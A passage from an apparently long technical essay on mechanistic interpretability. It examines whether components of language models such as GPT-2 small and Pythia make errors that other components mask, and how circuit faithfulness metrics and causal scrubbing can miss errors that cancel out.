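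The same behaviour in L10H7 can thus look like a correction or a mistake. After "All's fair in love and", an early part of the network promotes the wrong word and L10H7 suppresses it. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers promote the right word and L10H7 suppresses that. If the head's job is to suppress words the network is about to copy, it does its job on both prompts. If its job is to suppress only wrong copies, it fails on the second prompt and the name movers mask the failure. McDougall and colleagues' evidence supports the broader description, since the mechanism in the weights does not depend on whether the copy is right.

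### An error or a first estimate

Whether L10H7 corrects an error after "All's fair in love and" also depends on whether the early push towards "love" was an error. Words that have appeared in a text are more likely to appear again, so favouring "love" could be a reasonable first estimate. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes language models in general as working this way, with early layers favouring frequent words because they have little information about the context, and later layers revising most of these guesses.

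Rushing and Nanda discuss a related idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer takes its input as an estimate of the final output and adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. This would explain the backup name movers, which may simply be later heads that can do the same task but normally receive input in which it is already done. In support of this, Rushing and Nanda report that the backups also copy names in ordinary text, and start doing so in the indirect object task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers read. But the hypothesis does not fit every component, since heads that do basic work, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

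The way L10H7 uses the early push also suggests that the push is an estimate. On Harding's informal definition, the push would be an error if it led later parts of the network to treat "love" as the next word. L10H7 instead makes "love" less likely, which makes sense if the push means that the network is about to copy "love", as it is.

The best reason to speak of an error instead comes from the history of training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models through training on the same kind of sentence about two names. Early on, all the models they examined most closely went through a stage in which they preferred the repeated name. At the lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, although its general ability to predict text was improving. (Neither name was usually its top prediction,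 so this is a failure only if one compares the two names.)

Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. When they changed the name that the heads read at the first mention, the heads favoured the new name. The head that suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained model was almost inactive at this stage, with less than 1% of its attention on the second mention, compared with 85% a thousand training steps later. Copying the head's final weights into the early model raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85.

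Copying came first and caused wrong answers, and suppression developed afterwards. This kind of evidence was missing for the AND units in case 3, and it makes "correction" a natural word for what the suppressing head does. The evidence doesn't make the copying heads faulty on an etiological theory, since training may have kept them for helping to predict text in general. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first, but suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress.

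A push towards the wrong name also appears to survive in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, which nearly always prefers the right one. Disrupting the activations at the first mention of the repeated name raised the logit difference by 2.15 at the low point and by 2.08 at the end of training. Replacing the suppressing head's output with an average lowered accuracy to 78%, so on about a fifth of the prompts the right answer depended on that head.

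These results show that compensation occurs on ordinary inputs and affects the answer, but they do not show that any state was false. The activations at the first mention of "John" may only record that "John" is there, which is true, and a head that copies "John" from that position has copied correctly. The increase of 2.08 has the same weakness as the margin test, because disrupting a part that works properly can also produce it.

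The late MLP layers in Chinchilla lower the model's preferred token even on prompts where it is right. They do this regularly, and in proportion to how strongly earlier layers favour the token, which counts against calling it an error that the other layers mask. These layers may also improve the predictions by preventing overconfidence, as the negative name movers might. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence while most heads increase it, though they caution that this may be a side effect and not the head's purpose. If a component's job is to prevent overconfidence, a single prompt can hardly show that it failed, because one can only judge whether 80% is the right probability for "war" by looking at many similar cases.

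Some heads in GPT-2 small favour the wrong name, which is the one repeated in the prompt. Before any ablation, one of the eight backup name movers mostly copies the first mention of that name. Another seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second mention. Both work against the right answer on prompts that the model nearly always gets right. But they do this routinely, so the more likely mistake is to class them as name movers that should find the indirect object. A head that tracks subjects is working correctly when it copies the repeated name, because that name is the subject of its clause.

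### Wrong steps on the way to a right answer

An intermediate result could be a clearer example, because it can be plainly true or false. Suppose someone asks a model which country a film's director was born in. The model might first identify the director and then recall the director's country of birth. If it identified the wrong director, but that person was born in the same country, the answer would still be right. The model would be right by coincidence rather than by correcting the error, but as with the two wrong gates on (1,1,1,1), anyone who looked only at the answer would miss the error.

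Models answer some two-step questions correctly even though they fail one of the steps when asked about it separately. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) attributes such cases to shortcuts, and its experiments suggest that direct recall of the answer plays a larger part in weaker models and on harder questions. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a model that takes a shortcut does not form an internal representation of the intermediate person or thing. If so, the network has skipped the step rather than made an error in it.

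A model's explanation of its own reasoning is no better guide. *NeuroFaith* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered "France" but wrongly named the film director Alain Resnais as the intermediate step. Resnais did not appear when the researchers translated the model's internal states into words. The explanation was wrong, but nothing indicates that the computation that produced the answer was wrong too. In another example, the model gave no intermediate step, but the researchers found the right one in its internal states.

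*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a similar case in arithmetic, an analysis of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of the model's features perform calculations, while others act like entries in a rough table, such as "add something near 36 to something near 60". Because 59 is near 60, this rough feature is accurate, though less precise than the answer. An observer who took it to mean "add 36 and 60" would wrongly conclude that it gives 96 and that the rest of the network corrects this to 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the 1, and left out the rough table.

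The partial sums that Pîslar and colleagues looked for in GPT-2 small are still a possible example of a masked error. Nobody has shown whether the middle layers sometimes contained a wrong sum or a different quantity.

### What would establish a natural masked error

To establish a masked error, researchers would need to show several things about the same component and the same input:

- the unaltered network answers an ordinary input correctly;
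- evidence from other inputs or other uses of the component's output shows what it is supposed to do;
- on this input it does something else, and the difference is not just that its output is provisional or approximate;
- the answer becomes wrong, or much less certain, if the compensating parts do not respond, and correcting the component prevents this.

The second condition rules out failures found only by inventing a job for the component. The third excludes first estimates, and the last excludes departures from the job that would have made no difference anyway. When two errors cancel, as on (1,1,1,1), correcting either component alone makes the answer wrong and correcting both makes it right again, so the last condition would need a small change.

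| Evidence | Ordinary input and unaltered network | A part fails at a job shown elsewhere | Other parts make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair after an ablation | No | Yes, but the researcher causes the failure | Yes, usually in part |
| Context restoration | No, someone has damaged the input | Not shown | The network recovers, but not necessarily from a part's error |
| Copy suppression in GPT-2 small | Yes | No, early parts copy and L10H7 suppresses as usual | L10H7 opposes the copied word, whether right or wrong |
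| Copying and suppression in Pythia | Yes, at the end of training | No, the copying heads copy what they read | Yes, accuracy falls to 78% without the suppressing head |
| Right answers to two-step questions | Yes | Not shown, the model may skip the step | Not shown |

None of this evidence meets all four conditions. Dahiya and Blondin's study comes closest. It would be enough to show that trained networks contain masked errors if any push towards the wrong answer counts as an error, but not if a component has to fail at its own job.

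GPT-2 small would be a good place to look for masked errors. In the wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues traced, other words in the sentence had misdirected the name movers through the S-inhibition heads. The same disturbance probably also occurs, in a milder form, on prompts that the network gets right.

A researcher could search those prompts for a name mover that attends mostly to "John", and check that the same words disturb it in the same way on prompts where the network answers incorrectly. The researcher could then hold the other heads at the values they have on a similar sentence without the disturbing words. If the network then answered "John", and answered "Mary" again once the researcher corrected the name mover's attention, the other heads would have been masking an error. The researcher would still have to decide whether the error belonged to the name mover or to the S-inhibition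 heads that misdirected it.

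## What faithfulness scores do with errors that cancel

Researchers usually score a whole circuit by how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour, and rarely check individual heads on individual prompts. But a circuit can leave out both a component that makes an error and the one that corrects it, and still match the network's output because the two cancel. A high score is therefore poor evidence that every part of the network worked correctly.

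### How researchers score a circuit

A researcher runs a circuit on its own by ablating everything outside it and letting the remaining parts compute as usual. Wang and colleagues did this with the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and compared its average logit difference with the full model's. The model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

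Many later studies use a ratio instead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is a measure such as the logit difference and "empty" is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does exactly as well as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit.

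Faithfulness scores can also fall below 0, the score of the empty circuit, or above 1, the score of the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48. The parts left out of that circuit must have lowered the logit difference on balance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one indirect object circuit for GPT-2 scored −0.85 on sentences about three people.

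### An error and its correction on one input

Suppose three parts of a network, A, B and C, add +3, −2 and +2 to the logit difference on some input, and the empty circuit scores 0. B's contribution is an error and C compensates for it, so the total is +3.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
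| B and C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit that contains only A has a perfect score, although it omits both the error and its compensator. A researcher who noticed B and added it would see the score drop to 0.33, and might well remove B.

Wang and colleagues knew that faithfulness alone was not enough. They imagined a network with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful explanation but has missed half of the mechanism. They therefore added a completeness check. For every subset K of the circuit's parts, the researcher removes K from both the circuit and the full model, and the gap between their scores,

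|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|,

should stay small. (F is the average logit difference.) In the imagined network, removing the circuit that the researcher found leaves nothing of the explanation, while the model still works, so the gap is large.

The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets built up one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The first two methods produced only small gaps, but the third produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the check.

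The circuit containing only A passes this check in both possible cases. With nothing removed, the circuit and the model both score 3. With A removed, both score 0, because the model's remaining contributions, −2 and +2, cancel. Whenever contributions are additive, removing a subset K of the circuit changes both scores by the same amount, so the gap between them always equals the total contribution of the parts left out of the circuit. The check removes only parts that are in the circuit, so it never tests B and C separately.

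Wang and colleagues' third criterion, minimality, doesn't help to choose between the circuits either. A circuit is minimal if each of its parts makes a difference once some set of other parts is removed. A meets this criterion, but so does the circuit with all three parts, since removing B alone changes the total by 2. Both circuits therefore meet all three criteria, although only one contains an error.

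Several recent papers also measure the effect of removing the circuit from the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the name "completeness" for a different test, in which the model without the circuit should score about as low as the empty circuit. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports the share of the effect that disappears, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a similar measure called "kill" because other components may compensate for a missing circuit. Circuit A gets a perfect score on all three, because after it is removed, the contributions of B and C add up to zero.

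Removing A and C together leaves only B's −2, so the loss is 5/3, or 167%, of the effect. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports values above 100% as they are, whereas *Slaying the Hydra* caps the effect at one so that a circuit doesn't score higher when removing it does more damage than removing all candidate parts. The cap is sensible for that purpose, but it would give A and C a perfect removal score and hide the evidence that another component was working against them.

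Ablating B alone is a much simpler experiment, and it exposes B because the logit difference rises from 3 to 5. If A were the whole mechanism, the difference would not change. Testing every head in GPT-2 small this way takes only 144 ablations. If C computes its +2 from B's output, the researcher also has to freeze C, or the difference will stay at 3.

Something like this happened with real heads when Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no negative or backup name movers. The simpler circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the fuller circuit's differed by 0.46. Leaving out heads that push in opposite directions therefore improved the score, though the negative heads' push need not be an error. The completeness check helped somewhat here. When Wang and colleagues removed whole groups of heads, the model did much better than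 the simpler circuit, as expected if the model still had backups that could take over. B and C do not react to the loss of A, so the same check can't find them.

### Rewarding performance or closeness

A faithfulness score of 1.67 can be better or worse than a score of 1, depending on the researcher's aim. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want to find the parts that help a model do a task, while others want every part with a strong effect, including those that make the model do worse. The benchmark has a separate measure for each aim.

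Both measures evaluate a method for finding circuits, not a single circuit. The method builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them, and the researcher plots faithfulness f against size k. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best:

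CPR = ∫ f dk  CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

In the example with three parts, let each part count as a third of the network, and join the points with straight lines.

| Order in which the method adds parts | Faithfulness at each size | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C, then B | 0, 1, 1.67, 1 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| A, then B, then C | 0, 1, 0.33, 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| A, then two parts that contribute nothing | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

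CPR is highest for the method that leaves the error until last. CMD is the same whichever of B and C comes first, and it is worse than for a network where A alone produces the answer. CMD therefore reflects the cancellation, which the score of circuit A does not, because it also covers a larger circuit that contains only one of B and C. Mueller and colleagues suggest CMD for researchers who want to explain the full algorithm, and it is the right choice for anyone interested in masked errors.

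CMD does not always reveal the pair. If a method adds B and C in the same step, the curve stays at 1. That could easily happen with only ten sizes, because the last steps are large, from 20% of the connections to 50% and then to 100%.

A pass mark can hide a missing part. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the model's normal and corrupted performance. A and C recover 167%, so they pass. The only sign of the missing part would be the score above 100%, which the paper separately treats as overshoot.

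### Errors that cancel between inputs

Errors can also cancel when a faithfulness score averages over inputs. Suppose a model's logit difference is 3 on each of two inputs, while a circuit's is 5 on one and 1 on the other. Both averages are 3, so the circuit gets a perfect score even though it is off by 2 on each input. Computing the ratio of circuit to model for each input before averaging also gives a perfect score, because 1.67 and 0.33 average to 1.

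The average shows the mismatch only if it ignores the sign of each gap. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness this way, for example as the average of |model − circuit| or of its square. In the case above, the average absolute gap is 2.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the indirect object circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, with extreme outliers beyond that range. The paper warns that a circuit like this may be partly optimised to balance scores far above 100% against scores below 0%.

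Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think that most of this variation is harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio, and a ratio becomes huge when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose the model's effect is 4 on one input and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.6. The circuit is off by 0.5 both times, but its faithfulness is 0.875 on the first input and 6 on the second. The overall verdict depends heavily on the order of the calculation:

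| Calculation | Distance from perfect faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Divide on each input, then average the distances | 2.56 |
| Average first, then divide | 0 |
| Add up the sizes of the gaps, then divide by the model's total effect | 0.24 |

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks, including subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In one set of agreement prompts, most scores were close to perfect but one was off by 20. They had found a separate circuit for each prompt, so this wasn't caused by one circuit having to serve many prompts. The worst ratios generally came from prompts on which the model's own effect was close to zero, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

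Their explanation is that a few important connections contribute much more when the model's effect is strong, while the many minor ones contribute about as much whether it is strong or weak. The important connections therefore account for most of a strong effect but a smaller share of a weak one, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the effect on prompts where it is weak.

This result is relevant to masked errors because a small total can also come from large contributions that nearly cancel, such as +3 and −2.9. If circuits often included one side of such a pair and omitted the other, the raw gap would be large when the model's effect was small. Wu and colleagues found the opposite tendency, so omitting one side is probably not the usual reason for extreme scores. The finding doesn't cover circuits that omit both sides, which leave almost no gap.

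Wu and colleagues recommend averaging before dividing. Methods for finding circuits usually average over prompts too, and this order penalizes errors less on prompts where the model has hardly any effect. But it also lets gaps with opposite signs cancel, so the circuit in the second row of the table gets a perfect score despite being wrong on both inputs. The calculation in the third row keeps the smaller penalty but prevents the gaps from cancelling.

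They also noticed that the score for a single prompt can get worse as the circuit grows. On the prompt with the extreme score, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 with more. They say that a small circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence while computing something quite different on others. To reduce this noise, they give each circuit the worst score among the larger circuits that the same method produces. Under that rule, circuit A would no longer be perfect, because adding B or C alone moves the score 0.67 away from 1. The rule would therefore also detect when a circuit leaves out both an error and the component that compensates for it.

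### Swapping what a hypothesis treats as equivalent

A circuit only specifies which parts matter. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a fuller hypothesis about what each part computes. Suppose someone claims that one part only registers whether a number is greater than 3. Its activation for 5 should work just as well as its activation for 8, so the researcher swaps them. The researcher makes such swaps throughout the network. Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis may receive activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average loss should not change.

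In 2023, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reported tests of the method on small artificial programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a particular order, and the 24 hypotheses tested differed about that order. The loss after swapping was 0 for correct hypotheses and rose with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis. But the post also describes wrong hypotheses that pass.

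In the first example, the task is to compute the XOR of two bits. The program returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random.

| Input | Right answer | Program's answer | Error | Average error after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0,1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
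| 1,0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The program gets worse on two inputs and better on the other two, and the average error stays at 0.5. (The experiment gave 0.51 because of random sampling.) By this measure the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, although it is false.

Errors can also cancel in a program that does better than guessing. In the second example, the task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1. The program adds them correctly and then adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. Under the hypothesis, the program ignores the last number. Half of the swaps leave that number unchanged. A quarter change +1 to −1, which removes the error, and a quarter change −1 to +1, which raises it to 4. The average error is still 2, far below the 6 that random labels give.

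The sameness detector has the same weakness. In case 1, gates B₁ and B₂ output 1 only for (0,0). If a researcher believes that each gate signals whether its two inputs match, scrubbing may replace a gate's output for (1,1) with its output for (0,0), or the reverse.

| Inputs | Wrong answers before swaps | Wrong answers after swaps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs match (4 inputs) | 2 | 2 |
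| One pair matches (8 inputs) | 4 | 4 |
| Neither pair matches (4 inputs) | 0 | 0 |

The total is six wrong answers both before and after the swaps, so the false hypothesis passes. The difference is visible on individual inputs. On (1,1,1,1), the circuit is right before the swaps only because both gates err, and it is wrong half the time afterward. On (0,0,1,1), it is wrong before the swaps and right half the time afterward. By contrast, the same false description scores only 62.5% on interchange intervention accuracy.

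This kind of cancellation can happen only in a network that sometimes does badly, because otherwise no swap can make it do better. The circuit in case 3 is always right. Testing the claim that its gates alone signal sameness and the AND units don't matter, by swapping each unit separately, raises the error rate from 0 to 43%. But if the claim is that a gate and its AND unit *together* signal sameness, the error rate stays at 0. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes that a hypothesis that treats a group of parts as one unit is only a claim about the group's inputs and outputs.

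The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs instead of the average. A commenter proposed testing a hypothesis with the most harmful swaps it allows. Picking the worst swap for each input raises the error from 0.5 to 1 in the XOR example and from 2 to 3 in the other. Another commenter asked why the method compares losses instead of the network's outputs before and after the swaps. Two networks can have the same average loss while giving very different answers, and comparing their outputs on each input would reveal the difference.

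Comparing outputs solves the problem of errors that cancel between inputs, although researchers disagree about whether an explanation should have to reproduce noise. But it can't detect missing components whose outputs cancel within a single input. Suppose a network adds the outputs of three components, two that each compute sin(x) and one that computes −sin(x). The result is sin(x). An explanation that includes only one of the sin(x) components has the same output as the network on every input, so comparing outputs cannot show that the other two components are missing.

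Swapping in activations from other inputs can reveal a pair of errors that cancel, if the researcher swaps the two components separately. Suppose component B wrongly lowers the logit difference by 2 on one input in four, component C raises it by 2 on just those inputs, and a hypothesis treats both as unimportant. If the researcher takes both activations from the same other input, the errors still cancel. If each activation comes from a different randomly chosen input, B's error appears without C's correction 3 times in 16, and the correction appears without the error equally often. The average change in the logit difference is still zero, because changes of −2 and +2 are equally common, but the average size of the change is 0.75. The researcher therefore has to swap the components separately, so that the errors don't cancel within an input, and ignore the sign of each change, so that the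 changes don't cancel in the average.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. For pairs of circuits of the same size, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, including prompts the model got wrong. They then checked which circuit had the higher faithfulness score on a separate set of prompts. Their main score was based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

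On four tasks in pretrained language models, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. These figures are for ablations that use activations from other prompts. The losses were mostly small, and agreement within the misranked pairs differed by about one or two percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also natural, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged.

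The results were much worse when Geng and colleagues replaced activations with zero. In one experiment, on the task of completing a range of years with a later year, they made new circuits by swapping some parts of a published circuit for others. The score misranked 53.4% of pairs of circuits, and the circuit it ranked higher agreed with the right kind of answer 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

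Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally respond to signals from outside it, and an ablation replaces those signals. To test this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values, without changing the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals whose restoration made the score favour the better circuit, including on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough. This is strong evidence that the context can decide the ranking, but weaker evidence about how often it is the main cause, because they tried up to 50 sets for each pair, and the restored signals may have supplied information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

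An ablation can remove a compensator in this way. Suppose a circuit contains A and B but not C, and the researcher replaces C's activation with one from a prompt on which B made no error. C then contributes nothing, B's −2 goes uncorrected, and the circuit scores 0.33. A circuit of the same size that contains A and an idle part scores 1. The circuit with the idle part therefore gets a higher faithfulness score than the one that includes B, which makes a real error.

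Under Geng and colleagues' test, this would not be a misranking, since both circuits still give the right answer. They acknowledge that a circuit can match a model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Changing the formula doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Among the circuits that automated methods found for the four tasks, there were 1,354 comparisons in which three different faithfulness scores all ranked the worse circuit higher.

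A score can also apply to a larger circuit than the one a researcher describes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Researchers commonly evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component that sends a signal within it, even if the method used to find the circuit selected only one of those connections. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A published diagram could therefore omit the connection through which an error reaches the component that compensates for it, even though the researchers kept that connection when they scored the circuit.

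## Must a correct explanation include the errors and their correction?

A circuit diagram that leaves out both an error and the component that corrects it can still predict every answer the network gives. Omitting details is not in itself a fault. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithms that interpretability researchers look for as "faithful simplifications" of a network's details. The disagreement is about which details a simplification may omit. One standard counts an explanation as correct if it accounts for the behaviour in question, and treats deviations that don't affect this behaviour as noise. The other requires the explanation's steps to be the network's own, including those that cancel each other out.

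### Explaining the behaviour and ignoring noise

The developers of causal scrubbing at Redwood Research came close to the first standard when they chose to compare a network's average loss before and after swapping activations, rather than the full distribution of outputs. They objected that noise may cause part of a network's behaviour, and a full match would force researchers to explain the noise too. For example, researchers would have to explain every output of a network with random weights, although that network does nothing interesting.

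The same applies to small variations in a trained network. GPT-2 small's logit difference might be 3.4 on one prompt and 3.7 on another because of many tiny influences that follow no pattern. Listing them would not help us understand how the network finds the indirect object.

But an influence can leave the answer unchanged without being noise in this sense. In the earlier example, component B lowers the logit difference by 2, component C raises it by 2, and the total is 3. If this happens whenever a certain kind of word appears, the two contributions are large and follow a rule. The random network gives us a reason to ignore influences that follow no rule, but that reason does not apply to B and C.

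The first standard also depends on how one describes the behaviour. An explanation of why GPT-2 small *usually* names the indirect object can ignore the prompts on which it doesn't, but an explanation of which name it gives on each prompt must include them.

### Matching the network's own steps

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi give a precise version of the second standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful over some set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own.

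The sameness detector shows the difference. In case 1, both gates output 0 on (1,1,1,1), although both pairs match.

| | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with two sameness gates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation with two NOR gates | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both explanations give the right answer, but only the one with NOR gates gives the right intermediate values. A correct explanation must therefore include the two 0s that cancel, but it does not have to describe them as errors, because a NOR gate that outputs 0 for (1,1) is working properly. Two researchers who disagree about whether B₁ has malfunctioned can give equally faithful explanations, as long as both include its output of 0.

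The definition compares activations layer by layer, so it can miss cancellation within a layer. Suppose two heads in the same layer write opposite values into the residual stream. The network adds these values together before any later layer uses them, so an explanation that omits both heads still matches the stream after that layer. Partial cancellation is possible in GPT-2 small, where L10H7, the head that suppresses copied words, is in the same layer as one of the name movers. Requiring an explanation to match each head's output would make it include such a pair.

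A replacement can also match a layer's values without matching its mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies transcoders, which are simplified replacements that read a layer's input and predict its output. In this example, the original layer computed the absolute value of each number in a list. When Olah made one particular list account for 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a special feature for it, although the original layer treated that list like any other. Olah calls the work very preliminary and notes that having to predict the right state after every step limits how far a replacement can diverge. For example, two sorting programs whose memory must match after every operation are probably the same program.

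Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the causal structure of an explanation should match the network's at each stage. Researchers can test this by changing intermediate values as well as observing them. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post on trained transformers in which most weights are zero, presents evidence suggesting that circuits that explain these models' performance on narrow tasks do not reflect their true computations.

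The second standard doesn't demand a perfect match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a maximally precise explanation would capture a lot of noise, and they think the right precision depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe may take a more precise explanation than steering a model does. Under both standards, researchers can ignore small deviations, but they measure them in different places. An explanation that omits B and C is off by 0 at the output and by 2 at each of the two components.

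One might object that a network has no single set of steps for an explanation to match. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the same copying task, using groups of tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections found with most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that search methods return one of a set of interchangeable circuits.

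This is a good reason not to call any one of those circuits *the* mechanism. It is a weaker reason to give up the second standard, because the network's activations on a given input are fixed. If several connections perform the same function at once, a full account of the steps includes all of them.

### Whether circuits reproduce a network's mistakes

Researchers can use a network's wrong answers to check whether a circuit omits something important. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues divided prompts into those the full network answered correctly and those it answered wrongly. For each group, they measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the network, which for the second group meant the same wrong answer.

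They tested four kinds of circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. One was the published circuit of 26 heads. The other three came from automated methods. ACDC removes connections that make little difference, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. Here, all three were used to find circuits that matched the network's full output, whether or not that output was right.

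The table shows the results of replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. The last two columns cover only prompts with similar margins (the gap between the two names' scores).

| Circuit | Agreement on right answers | Agreement on errors | Right answers, similar margins | Errors, similar margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
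| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

Random guessing between the two names would match about half of the network's errors. The published circuit matched far fewer because it usually gave the right name where the network gave the wrong one. Its faithfulness score was still 0.956, close to a perfect 1.

Circuits reproduce the network's errors less well than its right answers, and small margins between the two names' scores don't fully explain why. A small margin does let a slight distortion change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired 805 of the 884 errors with right answers whose margins were within 0.1 of the errors' margins. If small margins were the whole explanation, circuits would do about equally badly on both members of a pair. Instead, the gap between right answers and errors stayed at about 80 percentage points for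 three of the circuits and fell from 57 to 40 points for the EAP-IG circuit.

The gap was smaller in some other settings, though not always for a good reason. On the task of completing a Python function's documentation, the gap for a published circuit fell from 41 to 8 points when activations from other prompts replaced the averages, mainly because its agreement on right answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%. With averages, the EAP-IG circuit for this task did better on errors (69.4%) than on right answers (65.6%).

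Margins mattered more on multiple-choice science questions. On one set of questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors. That apparent disadvantage on errors disappeared when the comparison was limited to right answers with margins similar to those of the errors, of which the circuit reproduced only 46.7%. For Gemma 2 on an easier set, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at several circuit sizes. Matching was less informative for subtraction, where only 20 of 56 errors could be matched with a right answer.

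Errors were also rare in the indirect object data, so they had little influence on the search methods. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit in Gemma 2 on the harder science questions. A circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced only 54.4% of those errors, compared with 80.3% of the right answers. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect object task raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

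Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the published circuit. They searched for combinations of attention head and sentence position that it had omitted, and added 63 of them. They tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the network got wrong. It reproduced 137 more of the network's errors than the original circuit did, raising the share reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. It also reproduced 106 fewer of the network's right answers, a drop of 0.41 percentage points.

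Two controls suggest that the choice of heads mattered. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced 17.3% to 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the published circuit's scores towards the repeated name, by enough to lose about as many right answers, reproduced 20.4%.

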